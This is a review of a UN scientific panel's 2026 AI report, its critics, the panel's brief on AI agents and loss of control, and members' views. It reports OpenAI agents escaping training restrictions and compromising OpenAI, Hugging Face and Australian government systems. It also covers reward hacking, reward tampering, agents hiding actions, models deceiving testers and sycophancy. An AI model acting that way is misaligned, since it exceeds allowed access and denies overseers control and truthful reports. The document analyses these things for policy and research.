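Tucker and colleagues, whose criticism of the Panel's funding and disclosures appeared a week after the report, also argued that the report played down disagreement, though the Panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. Their argument is only partly right. The Panel describes the conflicting employment studies, economic forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a tenfold rise in output, and a dispute among experts over the role of AI in recent election interference.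 But these disagreements are among outside researchers. The report contains no minority view from any of the Panel's 40 members, and its passages on loss of control present no opposing school of thought. It also lacks the confidence ratings that the critics recommended for each finding, so readers must work out for themselves that the figures on computing power are better supported than the forecasts about agents.

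The critics also found the Panel inconsistent for warning that developers design their own safety tests while relying on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. One of their examples, METR's doubling time for software tasks, is weak because METR does not build the models it measures. A better example is the Panel's account of what AI can do in cybersecurity, which draws on a technical report and an announcement by Anthropic about its own model, Mythos. Figures from Mozilla, a user of the technology, offer some support, but the Panel does not explain how it allowed for a company's interest in making its product look powerful. The Panel may have had little choice but to rely on Anthropic's evidence, since outsiders could not freely test a model released only to selected organisations.

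Tucker and colleagues wrote that the report put frontier AI (the most capable models) and catastrophic risk first and treated existing harms and inequalities much more thinly. The report's text does not support the second claim. Most of the eight cross-cutting findings concern unequal access, concentrated power, disinformation, human rights and the conditions for useful AI, and only two deal mainly with testing and controlling advanced systems. The critics are right that the Panel never explains how it chose or ranked its topics. They also accused it of dwelling on untested governance frameworks instead of building on existing law. The Panel discusses few laws in detail, but it states that "most instruments needed already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them.

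Salvaggio (2026) points out in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that infer from inputs how to generate outputs. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined AI by its "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 kept a reference to design. The Panel mentions neither objectives nor design. Salvaggio attributes the omission to Bengio's concern with existential risk, which directs attention to what a system can do rather than who made it.

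That explanation is doubtful, because the OECD had removed the human role before the Panel existed. The rest of the report also assigns responsibility more clearly than the definition does. Salvaggio quotes with approval a passage that blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions", and the Panel writes elsewhere that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". But the Panel sometimes leaves out developers outside the definition, too. It writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" to prolong conversations, without mentioning that companies trained them to please their users. Lawmakers often copy definitions without the surrounding text, so the Panel would do well to mention developers in its next definition.

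An article in Tech Policy Press found a contradiction in the Panel's advice on infrastructure. The Panel warns that a few firms control AI's main inputs, but suggests that countries attract private investment to build their own data centres. Domestic firms might still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. The Panel acknowledges that a country can lose practical control through such dependence. It suggests that coalitions of countries could pool their resources, but does not say how they would avoid relying on the same suppliers.

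### The thematic brief of September 2026

In July the Panel named the environment, child safety and governance instruments among possible subjects for its first briefs, but it chose another because of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations escaped their restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human directing the individual steps.

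The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* as an "advance unedited version", to be updated later. The paper draws on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. People did stop the agents in this case, but the Panel concludes that this is no assurance that they could stop more capable ones.

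The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) lists three conditions that could together lead to loss of control: an agent has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intend), it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to do so. All three were present in the summer's incident, which adds to the laboratory evidence in the July report because it affected real companies.

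Of these conditions, the environment is the easiest to change. The Panel says people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and better barriers might have contained these particular agents. The Panel is more concerned that barriers designed today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them. Safety would then depend on the agents' goals.

Those goals come partly from training. Developers reward a model for good results, but they can only reward what they measure. A model may learn to exploit flaws in the measurement ("reward hacking") or to interfere with the measurement process itself ("reward tampering"). The Panel warns that agents trained with today's methods may develop their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done.

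OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* gives a slightly narrower account. The company first treated the intrusion as a security issue and later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". If so, the agents were still pursuing a task that people had set, but by means nobody wanted. The difference between the two accounts matters for predicting what agents will do when they have no hard task to solve, but it matters less to the victims. Reward hacking could connect the accounts, since an agent trained to score well may come to pursue the score instead of the task.

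The Panel does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, but it refuses to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI agents will stay controllable. This is a sound position for a scientific body, given that the evidence is one serious incident and some related research, though it gives governments little help in deciding how much to spend on prevention.

The brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments, but makes no recommendations. Incident reporting relates most clearly to the Panel's findings that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough of them to recognise every pattern. Two days after the brief appeared, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

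### How governments responded

At the launch in July, Guterres said "The science is here" (UN News, *‘The science is here’*, 2026) and urged leaders to act on the report "without delay". The Panel was to present its findings to governments at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and more than 30 of its members were due to attend.

The UN's preview of the meeting, republished in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), described two days of debate on how to regulate AI. The Panel may not prescribe policy, and the United States had opposed it as a step towards regulation, so this was an awkward way to introduce its report.

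Governments' positions were clearer by September. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and China took the opposite position. The two countries still reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents at about the same time.

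## What individual members say about AI risk

A joint report by 40 people shows little about what each of them believes. Ressa calls the Panel's findings the floor of its concern, which suggests that some members are more worried than the text indicates. Given the disclaimer in the United Nations' July report, others may be less worried.

Bengio and Ressa have said the most in their own names. At least ten other members spoke in Geneva in July or commented on the September brief, mostly on behalf of a working group whose conclusions they may not fully share. The remarks of 12 people cannot show how opinion divides among all 40 members.

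### Bengio on agents, deception and uncertainty

Bengio told governments in Geneva on 6 July that "intelligence gives power", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He expects this power to bring great benefits if people use it wisely, and great danger if they are reckless or use it to benefit a minority. He also thinks AI could cause catastrophic harm even without a malicious user, because nobody knows how to guarantee that it will follow instructions, norms or laws.

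Bengio worries most about agents. At a summit in India on 20 February 2026, he named the growing autonomy of AI systems as the change policymakers should watch more closely. A chatbot's user reads its answer and decides what to do with it, but an agent may work alone for hours or days, with internet access and its user's credentials, so a person has fewer chances to catch a mistake. Bengio was also concerned about interactions between agents, which he thought researchers had not studied enough, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

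In Geneva he also pointed to tests in which leading models deceived people or pretended to agree with the tester, which makes it harder to rely on the results.

After the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, Bengio blamed more than weak security. He said researchers had seen misaligned goals before, and that this raised "serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained" (United Nations, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). If Bengio is right, better barriers around each agent will not be enough, and developers will have to change how they train agents. Repeated failures are good evidence that today's training methods are unreliable, but they don't prove that no improved version could work.

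His alternative is "Scientist AI", which he is developing at LawZero. It would explain the world and estimate how likely a statement is to be true, but it would be non-agentic, meaning it would not pursue goals. Scientists could use it to answer questions, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

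Bengio told reporters at the July launch, without naming the project, that developers could build AI "heavily focused on honest answers and factuality", though this might not be the most profitable approach. Profit is a serious obstacle because customers who want work done may prefer a system that acts to one that only answers. A guardrail could be sold alongside agents, but it would have to recognise a harmful plan made by an agent that might be as capable as the guardrail.

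Bengio argues for acting early without relying on a forecast of AI progress. At the launch, he described several plausible futures, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. Some researchers believe progress is levelling off, while others expect the exponential trend to continue. Bengio saw no evidence of levelling off, but acknowledged that companies could "hit a wall" as soon as the next month.

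Progress could also accelerate. AI companies already use their own unreleased models to write most of the code for the next ones. If AI matched the best human AI researchers, a company could run millions of copies to design a better version, which would then design the next. Computer scientists foresaw this possibility, called recursive self-improvement, in the 1950s and 1960s. Bengio said some people in the companies thought it might be only 18 months to two years away, but he called himself "agnostic".

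The share of code that AI writes is fairly weak evidence of such an acceleration, because researchers also have to choose ideas, run experiments and pay for computing power, any of which could slow them down. But Bengio only needs to show that the fast scenario is plausible, because he wants governments to make decisions that work in every plausible scenario, and he thinks societies are unprepared for this one. Independent testing of models would be useful at almost any speed of progress, but a long pause in development would be a serious mistake if progress was about to level off anyway. So his principle supports some precautions without settling how far governments should go.

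Bengio also thinks other countries can catch up with the leaders if AI levels off soon, but if it keeps improving exponentially, he expects the gap to grow until economic power, military power and influence over public opinion become tools of domination. He sees no chance that most countries could manage this alone, and calls for a "coordinated international and democratic approach".

He was bluntest in Geneva, where he said that commercial and geopolitical interests largely determine the direction and speed of AI development. "In my opinion, this path is seriously dangerous," he said, and urged governments and the public to "wake up". He added that he had been deeply optimistic about AI for most of his career.

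### Ressa on facts, platforms and incentives

Ressa bases her argument on her experience as a journalist in the Philippines. She regards the systems behind social media as the first generation of AI. In an interview with UN News, she said they "pushed lies faster", and that posts containing fear, anger and hate went viral. At the July launch she recalled that lies had taken only days to destroy a reputation built over decades, and had made "the illegal look legal".

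She argues that without facts people cannot have truth, without truth they cannot have trust, and without all three they have no shared reality in which to argue, vote or hold a government to account. She said generative AI follows the same "playbook" but is faster, cheaper and more personalised, and she calls the result an "information Armageddon".

Ressa told reporters that 74% of the world now lives under autocratic rule, and that voters were electing illiberal leaders. She blamed technology companies for pulling societies apart. But autocracy has many causes, and the figure doesn't measure how much platforms contributed. Rita Orji, who spoke in Geneva for the working group on human rights, information and democracy, said that existing studies of AI persuasion measured only short-term effects and came from a few countries and languages. Ressa's own experience shows how much damage online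 lies can do, but researchers have not yet tested how much AI persuasion weakens a democracy over several years.

Ressa and Orji agree on remedies. Ressa thinks that earlier debates focused on moderating individual posts "while the system remained corrupted", and wants governments to regulate the machinery of persuasion and manipulation instead. Orji explained that moderators can take down a million posts but will still lose if the system is designed to create a million more. She wants governance to cover how platforms target users, what they amplify, and whether they value engagement over accuracy. Officials would then need to judge fewer individual statements, but they would still have to decide which kinds of amplification were harmful.

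Ressa accepts that AI can do good, but in the panel's press release she argued that "the forces driving AI forward" are not the ones "that will deliver its benefits". In Geneva she said that social media had promised to connect people but had instead pulled apart their shared reality. She said AI was transformative only when built around the people it was meant to serve, as with the eye screening in India, where a health system could act on the results.

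She illustrated the risks with three cases:

- Machine translation into Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".
- An AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could use the same skill to exploit such flaws.
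- The teenager whose mother testified to Congress had talked to a chatbot for months before his death in 2024. The case was settled in 2026, so no court decided what role the chatbot had played.

The Tigrinya case best supports Ressa's point about incentives, because companies have little commercial reason to perfect a product for a small and mostly poor market. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a counterexample, since a company developed it and three million researchers now use it. Ressa herself told the industry representatives in Geneva that the promise and the risk both "came out of your rooms". Companies clearly can deliver large benefits, at least to people with the laboratories and training to use them, but her argument is more convincing where people lack these.

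### What the co-chairs said at the launch

On 1 July, Ressa spoke first and made three main points to reporters: the pace of AI is not slowing, power is concentrating, and "control is not guaranteed". She stressed that the dangers were "happening now". Bengio repeated her themes but spent more of his time on what AI might become. In their written statements that day, however, Ressa warned of risks "to societies, to security, and to our species", while Bengio limited himself to what science "currently cannot guarantee".

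Neither Bengio nor Ressa would recommend a policy. Shortly after the US government allowed two withdrawn AI models back onto the market, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and make it harder to provide evidence. He said that truth gets distorted when it is mixed with preferences, as in the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. Ressa said this restraint made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

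They still came close to giving advice. Ressa listed independent assessment, national safety institutes and incident reporting among the ways to act, and complained that restraint on the most powerful systems depends on "developer goodwill". Asked what would happen if governments ignored the Panel, she said, "not as a panel chair", that journalists would have to take the matter to the people. Bengio said that most of the money in AI is private, and that more investment in independent research, including by psychologists and social scientists, would help fill the gaps in the evidence.

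The co-chairs went further than the Panel in a joint personal message published the same day. According to Media Rights Agenda, they wrote that competition was leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated", and that AI was "becoming a weapon and a tool of domination". The Panel had written only that the concentration of AI "could enable authoritarian capture". Quoting the co-chairs' message as the Panel's finding would therefore overstate what the 40 members agreed.

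Bengio told reporters that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the UN. Both are named, along with Mary Robinson and Helen Clark, on a declaration on AI from The Elders, a group of former political leaders. Both have also signed an appeal for international red lines, or limits that nobody may cross in developing and using AI. They can hardly be expected to give up their opinions for three years, but voicing them publicly makes it harder for people to tell which claims the Panel supports.

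### Safeguards for agents

Qinghua Lu, an expert in AI engineering at the Australian research agency CSIRO, is more confident than Bengio that existing methods offer a good start. "We are not starting from zero," she said when the Panel published its September brief. Like the brief, she pointed out that other high-risk fields already rely on several layers of safeguards. Lu doubts that these will be enough for more capable agents and wants "system-level assurance" that covers the AI and everything around it.

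Melahat Bilge Demirköz, a physicist, answered questions on 7 July on the basis of the July report. According to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, she similarly said that evaluators should examine a model together with its tools, environment and users. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once it can use a company's passwords. She added from her own field that it is unclear how legal frameworks apply to AI in space.

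Mennatallah El-Assady, who presented the findings on AI science in Geneva, was worried that safety tests depend on what developers choose to show outsiders. She was also concerned that nobody has an established way to monitor how several agents use tools together or to trace the agents' claims to a source. She called better auditing and interpretability, the study of how models work internally, a "critical bottleneck".

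Lu's layers are compatible with Bengio's doubts about training, since developers could use them while looking for a better way to train agents. It is less clear whether the layers would work against an agent that can plan around them. Lu seems to recognise this problem, since she says protections must "remain effective as agents' capabilities grow".

Balaraman Ravindran, who spoke for the working group on security and the environment, said that alignment also depends on geography, because developers have less data from the Global South and understand local conditions less well, which makes it harder to predict how their models will fail there. He called for countries to develop safety standards together instead of leaving them to competition between companies or states. His own "key takeaway" was that AI still has immense potential, provided that governments act together to address its risks.

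### Children's rights and safety

Sonia Livingstone told governments on 7 July that in homes, schools, workplaces and communities, the evidence that AI violates human rights is often "much more compelling" than the evidence that it supports them. She considered AI's promise substantial in specialist fields. She was speaking partly for the Panel, but her comparison is starker than the July report's stated aim of balance would suggest.

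Her evidence on children included a national US survey in which one in three had discussed serious emotional matters with an AI companion. Child-safety tests of 32 AI models found consistent failures, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*.

Even so, Livingstone opposes solving the problem "by restricting children". Earlier in the same session, a Spanish minister had described a bill to limit under-16s' access to digital networks, and Canada's ambassador a proposed law to keep them off social platforms and chatbots until companies proved these safe. Livingstone objected that children also have rights to information, education, expression and participation. She wants safeguards built into training data, models, public purchasing and deployment, and supports Guterres's proposed AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would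 test systems for child safety before children could use them.

Livingstone and the Canadian government both want companies to prove that their products are safe, but they differ over children's access in the meantime. Canada's approach would deny children useful products along with harmful ones, while Livingstone's could leave them exposed to harm if companies were slow to comply. She also counts lost benefits as a risk to human rights, which helps explain her choice.

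Anna Korhonen, who presented the findings on culture, autonomy and child safety, also wants companies to make products safe by design. She said much of today's AI was "too risky for children" and that companies would need incentives to change this. She warned that AI toys could displace the human contact children need for their development.

### Benefits, jobs and open models

Joëlle Barral gave the most hopeful of the working groups' presentations in Geneva. She said that AI built for one well-defined task already delivers measurable gains in science, health, education and agriculture. For example, self-driving laboratories have increased the flow of data in materials research more than tenfold. She warned about general-purpose chatbots, which people consult about their health even though they weren't designed for clinical use, and about classroom AI that does students' thinking for them.

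Loreto Bravo, who spoke on the economy, told governments that the Panel had not concluded that AI would cause mass unemployment. The effects so far are mixed, and she expects them to depend on institutions, skills and how employers use the technology. Bengio finds the same evidence more alarming. He told reporters that employment studies take a year or two, so many describe the effects of older AI, and that the early signs among young workers might be a real warning. Bravo's account better describes what researchers have measured, but Bengio is right that it may not predict the next few years well. He too described the measured effect as small.

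Haitao Song, who presented the findings on governance, was more concerned with access. He said most countries have no part in setting standards because a few economies control the infrastructure and leading models. He called open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, an important opportunity for developing countries, though "not the solution to all".

Remarks by Livingstone and Orji point to the risks of that openness. Livingstone said offenders can now adapt open models using material that shows the sexual exploitation of children. Orji said that even small models can be trained to persuade as well as strong ones, which makes mass persuasion possible for almost anyone. None of the three was replying to the others, but their concerns conflict. Because the developer of an open model has given up control over it, a university in Uganda can adapt it to a local language, but the developer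 cannot stop a criminal from removing its safeguards.

There is less sign of a split between members who fear catastrophe and members who care about present harms. Livingstone, Orji and Korhonen spoke mainly about harms that researchers have already documented, but these were the subjects they had come to present. Leaving loss of control out of a short talk on children's rights is not evidence that the speaker doubts the danger. Bengio mentioned researchers who think AI has reached a plateau, but he did not say whether any of them sit on the Panel.
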